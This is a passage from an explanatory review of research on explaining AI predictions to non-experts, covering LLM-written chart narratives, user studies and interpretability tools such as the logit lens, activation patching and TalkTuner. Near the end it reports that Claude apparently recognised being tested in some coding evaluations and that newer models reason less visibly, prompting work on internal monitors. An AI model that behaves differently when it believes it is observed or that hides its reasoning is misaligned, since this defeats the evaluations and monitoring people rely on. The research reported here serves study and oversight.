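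Another metric depends on the share of causal phrases in the text, from a list of 19 that includes "therefore", "due to" and "as a result". A text with more of them scores as more narrative, whether or not the causes are real. Cedro and Martens themselves wrote a meaningless explanation to show that standard measures of vocabulary and style can't detect nonsense. It contains both "therefore" and "as a result", so counting causal phrases wouldn't detect it either.

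They also recommend telling the language model to identify the cause-and-effect mechanisms behind a prediction. This advice follows from the research on everyday explanation that Miller surveyed. But SHAP scores contain no mechanism, so the language model must supply one from general knowledge about borrowers, which may be unrelated to how the prediction model works. The phrases and pie charts that Qu and colleagues added to puzzling words are a safer way to give reasons because they came from the reviews themselves.

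### Seven charts with and without text

Truss and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how generated text affects people's ratings. In August 2026, they recruited 128 people online and showed each of them seven visual explanations, once with generated text and once without. Half saw all seven with text first, and the other half saw them without text first. The explanations included a credit model's global feature importance, a LIME chart of heart attack risk, a SHAP chart for one patient's risk of death, a beeswarm plot from a factory and a heatmap of a circuit board.

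OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the text from an image of each chart and some information about the model. Each text had six parts: the model's purpose, the type of chart, how to read it, what it showed in this case, an example or analogy, and what the result meant in practice. Without the text, participants still saw a short description of the situation, the data source and the name of the chart type.

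After each chart, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model worked and one about trusting its prediction.

| Average rating | Chart alone | Chart with text | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 | 0.35 |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 | 0.26 |

Both gains were statistically significant. Average ratings rose for all seven charts, and understanding rose most for the two that people had found hardest, the circuit board heatmap (0.53) and the beeswarm plot (0.41). People who rarely used explanation tools gained more than regular users. An earlier run with 63 other people and text from an older model, GPT-4o, produced similar gains of 0.43 for understanding and 0.30 for trust.

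The gains were uneven. With text, 55.5% of participants rated their understanding higher on average, but 25.8% rated it lower. The median change was 0.14, equivalent to rating one of the seven charts one point higher.

The experiment measured only perceived understanding, so the text may have taught people something or just made them feel that they understood. Truss and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities. The second is known as the illusion of explanatory depth.

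The time people spent gives some reason to suspect the second. The text for the circuit board heatmap was about 200 words long. Participants spent a median of 14.8 seconds on that page, including the time to enter their ratings, and 16.0 seconds on the same page without text. Most of them can't have read it all, yet this chart had the largest gain in understanding. They may have picked out the one sentence they needed, or simply having an explanation may have reassured them. In the earlier run, people spent nearly twice as long on pages with text as on those without, so skimming can't account for the gains there.

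Most of the participants also seem to have had more practice with these charts than a typical loan applicant. Of the 128, 59.4% said they used explanation tools at least once a week and only 18.8% said they used them rarely or never, although some may have counted ordinary chatbots. The larger gains among infrequent users suggest that applicants might benefit more, but those users also gave lower ratings to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

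The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on understanding. Participants who saw both versions could compare them, and may have guessed that the researchers expected the text to help. Truss and colleagues also compared the two halves of the sample on the first seven charts only, before anyone had seen the other version. Understanding was still 0.35 points higher with text. Trust was only about 0.1 points higher, which could easily be due to chance. This comparison uses half the data, so it doesn't rule out a real effect on trust.

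Even a real increase in trust would be good only if the models deserved it, and participants had no decisions to make and no way to check whether a prediction was right. GPT-5.6 Sol was also instructed to mention any accuracy improvements from the original studies, so participants read how much similar heatmaps had helped factory workers in Senoner and colleagues' experiment. That is a fair reason to trust the system, but it has nothing to do with understanding the heatmap. Only two of the seven texts contained such favourable figures, and trust still rose by 0.21 without them.

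The texts included both general help with reading a chart and an interpretation of the particular case. A person could explain what the dots in a beeswarm plot mean in a reusable note, without a language model. We can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain such a note alone would have achieved.

### Other comparisons of text and charts

Most other studies also rely on ratings. Dwiyanti and colleagues tested their package with seven participants, using a model that predicts liver disease from blood tests. The participants found the charts easier to understand with generated text than without it, a result the researchers call preliminary. Truss and colleagues cite an experiment by Paraschou and colleagues in which 56 people rated generated explanations as clearer and easier to use than LIME's.

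Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, surveyed a larger group. They turned SHAP explanations of Boston house prices into short three-part stories. The part labelled "and" gives the prediction and the reader's question, "but" presents the scores, and "therefore" draws a conclusion. Most of the wording follows a fixed script, and a language model writes only the closing summary. The stories also include the SHAP charts, so the survey compared charts with charts plus text.

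One set of stories explained why the model had not predicted a different price. The other covered what would happen if some features of the house changed. The analysis used 379 valid questionnaires from non-experts, 188 for the first set and 191 for the second. The table shows the share of people who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | Why not another price? Story | Why not another price? SHAP chart | What if features changed? Story | What if features changed? SHAP chart |
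|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 76.1% | 66.0% | 74.3% | 66.5% |
| Useful for answering the question | 85.6% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 75.9% |
| Doesn't reveal details of the model | 59.0% | 68.6% | 57.1% | 62.3% |

On average, people rated the stories about 0.15 points higher than the SHAP charts for ease of understanding on a five-point scale. The difference was statistically significant for both questions but small, considering that most people already found the charts easy.

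Ratings can also miss errors in a story. In Chao and colleagues' example, the three features with the largest scores were the number of rooms (−1.77), the share of poorer residents (+1.02) and the number of pupils per teacher (+0.75). The language model's summary attributed the above-average price mainly to these three. But the number of rooms had lowered the prediction, and the three scores add up to zero. A question such as "Did the number of rooms raise or lower the price?" would have shown whether the summary misled people, but the survey didn't include one.

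Spillner and colleagues' student dropout experiment showed that written descriptions can change people's decisions as well as their ratings, and not always for the better.

### Asking questions in a chat

With a fixed text, the designer has to guess what the reader wants to know. In a chat, the refused applicant could ask what would happen with a smaller debt, and the software could rerun the bank's model and report the new prediction. A chat is therefore a better response to the mismatch criticism than a narrative based on the scores alone.

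*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) compared a chat assistant with a dashboard in an experiment with 306 people. Participants judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy from 11 facts, such as income, loan amount and credit history. They first decided alone, then saw the AI's advice with explanations and could change their minds. Both times, they named the three features that had influenced them most.

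The dashboard and the chat offered the same five kinds of explanation: how one feature affects predictions in general, the SHAP scores for this applicant, the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the prediction for an altered application, and the path through a decision tree. In the basic chat, people chose from prepared questions. He and colleagues also tested a version where people could type their own questions and a language model wrote the answers from the results of the same methods.

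People who used the chat understood the AI system somewhat better than those with the dashboard and trusted it more, though He and colleagues describe the improvements as limited. Both groups clearly over-relied on the AI, and the language model made this worse. He and colleagues suspect that both interfaces made people think they understood the system better than they did, and that fluent answers made the explanations seem more plausible.

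This result affects how to read the higher trust that Truss and colleagues reported, because people in their experiment could express trust without consequences. Here, people acted on the AI's advice, and they followed too much of the bad advice as well. The participants were in the position of loan officers, so the experiment doesn't show how a chat would serve an applicant, who has no advice to accept or reject. An applicant could still be misled about what to change. A chat also depends on people noticing what information they lack, which the people Xuan and colleagues interviewed often failed to do.

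### Fixing the evidence before writing

*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes XstrAI, a system designed to keep a language model from adding to the scores or changing them. XstrAI writes separate explanations of the same medical prediction for patients, clinicians and data scientists. It starts with a record of the case that contains the prediction, the SHAP scores, the meaning of each feature and a list of claims the text must not make. All three explanations use this record, and no later step can change it.

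For each audience, a language model first plans what to mention, in what order and in what tone. A second step writes the text from the plan and the record. A different language model then checks the direction and relative size of the scores, whether the text suits the reader, and whether it contains invented facts, claims about diagnosis or causes, or medical advice. If the text fails, the reviewer sends it back with instructions, at most twice.

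The first draft for one patient listed all the main features as reasons why the model had predicted a stroke. Two of them, high blood pressure and gender, had negative scores, meaning they had lowered the prediction. The reviewer noticed this and asked for a new version that separated the features that raised the prediction from those that lowered it. The draft's mistake was the same kind as in the German credit example.

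Musicco and colleagues tested XstrAI on a diabetes model and a stroke model. They used another language model to extract the features from each text and check them against the record. They also compared XstrAI with simpler systems, including a single prompt that asked the same language model to write for a patient. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement with the scores, and the last column estimates the US school grade needed to read the text.

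| Text | Direction of effects | Order of importance | Reading level |
|---|---|---|---|
| XstrAI for clinicians | 1.00 | 0.99 | 17.1 |
| XstrAI for data scientists | 1.00 | 0.99 | 15.7 |
| XstrAI for patients | 0.70 | 0.79 | 12.1 |
| Single prompt for patients | 0.99 | 0.96 | 12.8 |

The texts for professionals were almost perfectly faithful to the scores, so generated prose doesn't have to distort them. But XstrAI's texts for patients, who are least able to notice a mistake, were the least faithful and fell well below the single prompt. Some of the shortfall may come from vague wording rather than reversed effects, because these texts deliberately leave out the numbers. They also remain fairly hard to read, whereas the policy that Abba Omar and colleagues gave their students asked for an eighth-grade level.

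The change in order was partly deliberate. Features that patients can influence, such as weight relative to height, moved up by 0.62 places on average, while features such as age moved down by 0.31. Patients might welcome this, but it could lead them to think that their weight mattered more to the prediction than their age when the scores showed the opposite. The new order is also hard to reconcile with the rule against lifestyle advice, because mentioning weight near the start suggests that losing weight would reduce the predicted risk. A SHAP score can't show whether it would, or by how much.

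Musicco and colleagues then used three other language models to judge the texts. All three matched every XstrAI text to its intended audience. The models also ranked the output of 14 systems for each audience, and XstrAI came first for patients and clinicians and third for data scientists. Its patient texts ranked first even though they preserved the direction of the effects less well than the texts from the single prompt, so the ranking is a poor guide to accuracy. The models' judgments of the clinician texts also varied widely.

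Finally, 15 people, five per group, each rated six texts written for their own group. The "patients" were lay people with no medical or technical training.

| Average rating (1 to 5) | Lay people | Data scientists | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| I understood the factors | 4.2 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
| Clear and easy to read | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.3 |
| Useful | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Increased my trust | 3.0 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
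| Took too much effort | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

Nobody rated a chart or another system's text for comparison, and five people per group are too few for firm conclusions. The clinicians' high ratings fit other evidence that prose can suit doctors. Truss and colleagues cite a 2026 radiology study by Spitzer and colleagues, in which a language model's step-by-step explanations improved diagnostic accuracy compared with its standard output. Those explanations gave doctors more to check than a narrated SHAP score does, because they included medical reasons for a diagnosis that doctors can compare with the scan and their own knowledge.

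The lay readers found the texts understandable but, on average, neither agreed nor disagreed that the texts had increased their trust. Musicco and colleagues see this as room for improvement. But the diabetes model was right only 68% of the time and the stroke model 77%, so a text that left lay readers' trust unchanged may have served them better than one that raised it.

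## Can non-experts work with the internals of a language model?

A language model can put importance scores into words, but it is a poor source on its own workings. Anyone can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, but the model predicts the reply like any other text, so the reply is not a record of what happened inside it. Mechanistic interpretability seeks a more direct account by studying how a network's internal parts produce its output. Researchers can change one of those parts and observe the effect, which they can't do with a finished chart of scores.

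But specialists build these tools for themselves, so non-experts face the same problem as before. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) point out in *PatchLens* that the standard software libraries require users to know how language models are programmed. The output can overwhelm specialists too. In *Circuits Updates*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe the sparse autoencoder, a common tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, such as one for arithmetic or one for distress. Even a short conversation can activate thousands to millions of patterns, which someone then has to interpret.

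### Reading a state and copying it

Each layer of a language model updates the vector (list of numbers) at every position in the text. The vector at one position and layer is called a state, or activation. Each word in the model's vocabulary also has its own list of numbers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by each word's list, number by number, and adds up the products to get one score per word. Softmax, the function that also produces attention weights, turns these scores into probabilities for the next word.

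The logit lens applies this final step to earlier layers. It shows which words the model would favour if it had to stop there. With h for the state and W for the table of word lists, the calculation is:

p = softmax(W h)

Suppose each state in a tiny model is a list of two numbers, and its vocabulary has three words, whose lists are (2, 0) for "France", (1, 1) for "Paris" and (0, 1) for "Rome".

| State | "France" | "Paris" | "Rome" |
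|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (1, 0) | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Last layer: (1, 3) | 9% | 67% | 24% |

The model answers "Paris", but the lens ranked "France" above "Paris" halfway through. Lincroft and colleagues found something similar when they gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". At the word "Tower" in layer 20, the lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third.

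This shows that the state contains information about France, not that the model uses it. A later layer may overwrite the information, and the model may rely on other information that doesn't appear among the top words. Activation patching tests what the model uses by copying a state from one run into another:

1. Run the Eiffel Tower prompt, which produces "Paris", and save its states.
2. Run "The Colosseum is in the city of", which produces "Rome".
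3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace one of its states with the saved state from the same layer.

Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" to "um", the last fragment of "Colosseum", and the model answered "Paris". Replacing that one state was enough to change the city in the model's answer. But the model may also store the location elsewhere, and layer 20 may not matter for other landmarks. To check, researchers repeat the test across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

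Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a more elaborate lens that reveals the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two of its predecessors. But such lenses have to be fitted to each model. Lincroft and colleagues preferred the original lens for their public tool because it works on any model without fitting, though they accept that it is less faithful.

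### Philosophy students try a research tool

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues held a workshop for 13 philosophy graduate students with no background in machine-learning research. The students used the logit lens in a programming notebook, which displayed the results as heatmaps of layers and positions. Ten of the 13 had little or no familiarity with heatmaps, and students struggled to connect the heatmaps to the model.

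The students came up with good questions. One looked for gender stereotypes with a prompt that paired "man" with "woman" and "actor" with "actress", then ended at "pilot". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the model output "co", presumably the start of "copilot". Nine of the ten students who completed the exercise found something potentially interesting, but they couldn't tell whether it held beyond their own prompt. The student who tried the "pilot" prompt was unsure how to draw "firm conclusions about general trends in model behavior".

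Writing code and designing an experiment were both obstacles. The lens works best when the next word is short and predictable, which rules out most ordinary sentences. Some students also became less confident that they could explain how language models work. Lincroft and colleagues see this as a correction, because the students who lost confidence were the most confident at the start.

### PatchLens against Transformer Explainer

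PatchLens replaces the code with a grid in a web browser. Each row is a piece of the prompt, each column is a layer, and each cell contains the top word from the logit lens. Users can click a cell to see other likely words, or drag it onto a second prompt's grid to perform a patch. A guided tutorial provides prompts that the researchers have already checked, along with hints and suggestions for users' own prompts.

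Lincroft and colleagues compared it with Transformer Explainer, a widely used teaching tool by Cho and colleagues. Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2, a small, older model, and shows how text passes through its components. Users can edit the text and the settings that control how the model chooses the next word. Cho and colleagues had found that its users answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who learned from blog posts or videos.

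The comparison covers 61 people recruited online, none with formal training in AI. Each used one of the tools and then answered 13 multiple-choice questions. The last two rows of the table show how many people raised each problem in their written comments.

| | PatchLens (32 people) | Transformer Explainer (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of correct answers | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Self-rated ability to explain the material (1 to 5) | 3.45 | 3.30 |
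| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |
| Wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Trouble operating the interface | 11 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar terms or missing background | 3 | 13 |

The experiment was too small to settle which tool teaches more. The researchers had calculated that it could reliably detect only a difference of 2.2 questions or more. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in scores runs from 2.78 questions in favour of Transformer Explainer to 0.34 in favour of PatchLens. Transformer Explainer may be clearly better, or the two may be about equal, but a large advantage for PatchLens is unlikely.

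Part of the gap may come from the wording of the test. In one question, three of the four answers, including the correct one, mentioned the model's "weights". Transformer Explainer uses that term, but the PatchLens tutorial does not. Without that question, the gap falls from 1.22 to 0.91. The Transformer Explainer group was also more interested in learning about AI at the start, but adjusting for differences between the groups did not narrow the gap.

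The scores don't show how much participants learned from either tool, because nobody took the test beforehand and every participant used a tool. Guessing would give 3.25 correct answers on average, but most participants used generative AI several times a week and may have already known some of the answers. The questions covered only what both tools could teach, such as that a chatbot produces its reply one piece at a time. They didn't cover what a patch proves, so someone could have answered all 13 correctly and still believed that the Colosseum experiment shows where the model stores the location of the Eiffel Tower.

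PatchLens users scored lower but rated their own understanding slightly higher. This could be another illusion of explanatory depth, but both differences are uncertain, and 15 of the 61 participants gave themselves the same rating on every topic.

The difference in what people typed is much clearer. PatchLens users often borrowed a form from the tutorial and filled in their own content. After a unit on contradicting the facts, for example, one told the model that cats are made up of small mice and left it to complete the sentence about dogs. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence, and 26 of the 27 prompts its users ran only added to it. But PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its tutorial suggests writing new ones. The result therefore shows that non-experts will experiment with a model's internals when a tool leads them to. It doesn't show that they are more curious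 about internals than about the model's general design.

### Is the interface the obstacle?

Lincroft and colleagues conclude from the comments that PatchLens users struggled with the interface. One spent a long time on dragging and dropping but wrote, "I don't think I got it to work". Transformer Explainer users complained more about technical terms, which the researchers take as a sign that they struggled with the material. If the researchers are right, a better interface could let many more people work with model internals.

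The evidence for this is weak. The comments were short, and the two researchers who sorted them into categories often disagreed at first. PatchLens also teaches hardly any technical terms, so its users had fewer to complain about. Of the 32 PatchLens users, 12 had trouble understanding what the rows, layers, cells or values meant, compared with 7 of the 29 who used Transformer Explainer. Someone who doesn't know what a layer is may simply call the grid confusing.

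The lower mental demand could mean that PatchLens made the subject easier or that its users had less to learn. Neither tool was easy to use. Both scored below the usual benchmark of 68 on a standard usability scale from 0 to 100, and PatchLens scored 59.1.

### Describing complex plots in words

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) kept the complicated plots and added text to explain them. Their website, ELIA, runs three analyses of a language model with 7 billion parameters, and a second model that can read images describes each plot.

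| Analysis | What it measures | Result for "The capital of France is" |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | How much each word of the prompt influenced each word of the output | "France" has the highest score |
| Function vectors | How closely the model's state resembles its average state for different kinds of task | Close to "next item" and "country capitals" |
| Circuit tracing | Which internal patterns are active in each layer, and how they influence one another | Patterns for grammar and countries lead to patterns for geographical knowledge |

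ELIA also checks the text by having the second model split its own description into separate claims. Software compares the numerical claims with the data, and the second model judges the vaguer ones. Across all the analyses, 628 of 667 claims (94%) passed. But the second model sometimes relies on general knowledge. It accepted a statement about what the early layers had done with a prompt partly because early layers generally handle grammar, which makes the statement plausible but doesn't confirm it for that prompt. The circuits themselves have better support, since switching off the patterns they identified changed the model's output far more than switching off random ones.

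Eidt and Feldhus tested ELIA on 18 computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models. Each answered nine multiple-choice questions. Novices got 95% right, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score (0.30) was not statistically significant, and Eidt and Feldhus conclude that ELIA reduced the barriers for beginners.

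Prior experience may still matter, because with 18 people a correlation must reach about 0.47 to be significant. The questions may also have been too easy to reveal a difference between the groups, since even the novices got nearly everything right. Nobody used ELIA without the generated text, so the study can't show whether the text helped. Participants often asked the researcher running the session for context, and the main circuit diagram overwhelmed some of them. Participants rated the attribution heatmap as the hardest display to use, although it also came with an explanation.

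### Learning about models and understanding one answer

PatchLens and ELIA can teach a curious person how language models work, but someone who receives a particular answer needs to know why they got it. If the bank used a language model to assess written loan applications, an applicant who had practised with PatchLens would know that the model predicted its refusal one piece at a time, but not what in their application had led to it.

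A specialist could try patching by writing a second application with a smaller debt, copying the model's internal states from its run on that application into its run on the first, and seeing which ones turn the refusal into an approval. This would show where in the model the debt matters. The applicant would learn more from simply running the model on the second application and reading the result. That doesn't require access to the model's internals, which only the bank or its supplier may have.

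General knowledge about models might at least make people more careful users, but the evidence conflicts. Lincroft and colleagues cite a study by Puppart and Aru in which a short lesson on how a model works and where it fails made people ignore more of its good advice but did not stop them from following its bad advice. They also cite a study by Clerc and colleagues in which a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's responses.

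### What a chatbot assumes about its user

A display of a model's internals can help users if it concerns something they know about, such as themselves. Chen, Wu and colleagues built TalkTuner (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024), which adds a panel beside a chatbot conversation. The panel shows the chatbot's current estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a confidence percentage for each.

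The estimates come from probes, simple formulas applied to a model's state. For each category, such as "female", a probe multiplies every number in the state by a fixed weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. Chen and colleagues trained the probes on artificial conversations in which language models played users with known characteristics. Users can also set a characteristic themselves, and the software then adds a fixed list of numbers to the chatbot's states and generates a new answer.

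This exposes assumptions that a user would otherwise have no reason to suspect. In one test, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. When a participant who had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives made the same change, the chatbot planned an eight-day trip instead.

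Nineteen people tried TalkTuner while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise programme. After six turns of conversation, the chatbot's estimates of their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, though they were less accurate for women than for men. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses because the chatbot had misclassified him as a woman. The panel accurately showed this error, which explained the suggestions.

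Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's estimates of them (6.11 out of 7), though five found the estimates uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy. Nearly half discovered biased answers by changing the settings. Participants' trust rose when the chatbot had described them correctly and often fell when they found stereotypes. Three noticed that they got more detailed answers as a man. Another, a woman who got better answers after setting her gender to male, said she was sad that these settings "didn't actually match my profile".

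TalkTuner addresses the mismatch criticism because users can ask how an answer would change and see the result at once. They can also check its estimates against what they know about themselves. But the panel covers only four characteristics, and an answer may depend on something else. All the participants had used chatbots before and had degrees, including nine with doctorates. Chen and colleagues did not test whether people could predict the chatbot's behaviour, so the evidence concerns what users noticed and how they felt.

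### Translating internal activity into text

A panel like TalkTuner's shows only what its designers thought to look for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method with no fixed list of topics. One copy of a language model turns an internal state into a paragraph of text, and another copy tries to reconstruct the state from that paragraph alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the text should come to contain the information in the state.

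When Claude had to complete a rhyming couplet, for example, the text showed that Claude had planned to end the line with "rabbit" before writing it. For 26% of the problems in one set of coding tests, the texts suggested that Claude had recognised it was being tested. The figure was below 1% in real conversations.

These paragraphs are far easier to read than a heatmap, but readable text can still be unfaithful. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note that the training doesn't explicitly reward text for being faithful or easy to interpret, though they found that the text became more informative during training. The method also invents details. One paragraph attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a conversation that did not contain it. A reader can catch that mistake by looking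 at the conversation, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way.

Lindsey (December 2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus from fully explaining neural networks to work that could improve safety within 18 months. One reason was that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal fewer problems. The team therefore wants better monitors that inspect internal activity directly, but it does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. One way to read that activity is to translate it into text, though Anthropic thinks this requires too much computation to apply to every word of a long conversation.

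The intended readers are researchers who investigate a model's misbehaviour, and they treat the text with caution. Anthropic advises looking for themes that recur across many paragraphs instead of trusting a single claim, and its researchers try to confirm their findings with other methods. A refused applicant who received only one paragraph about the decision could not look for recurring themes or check the claims another way.
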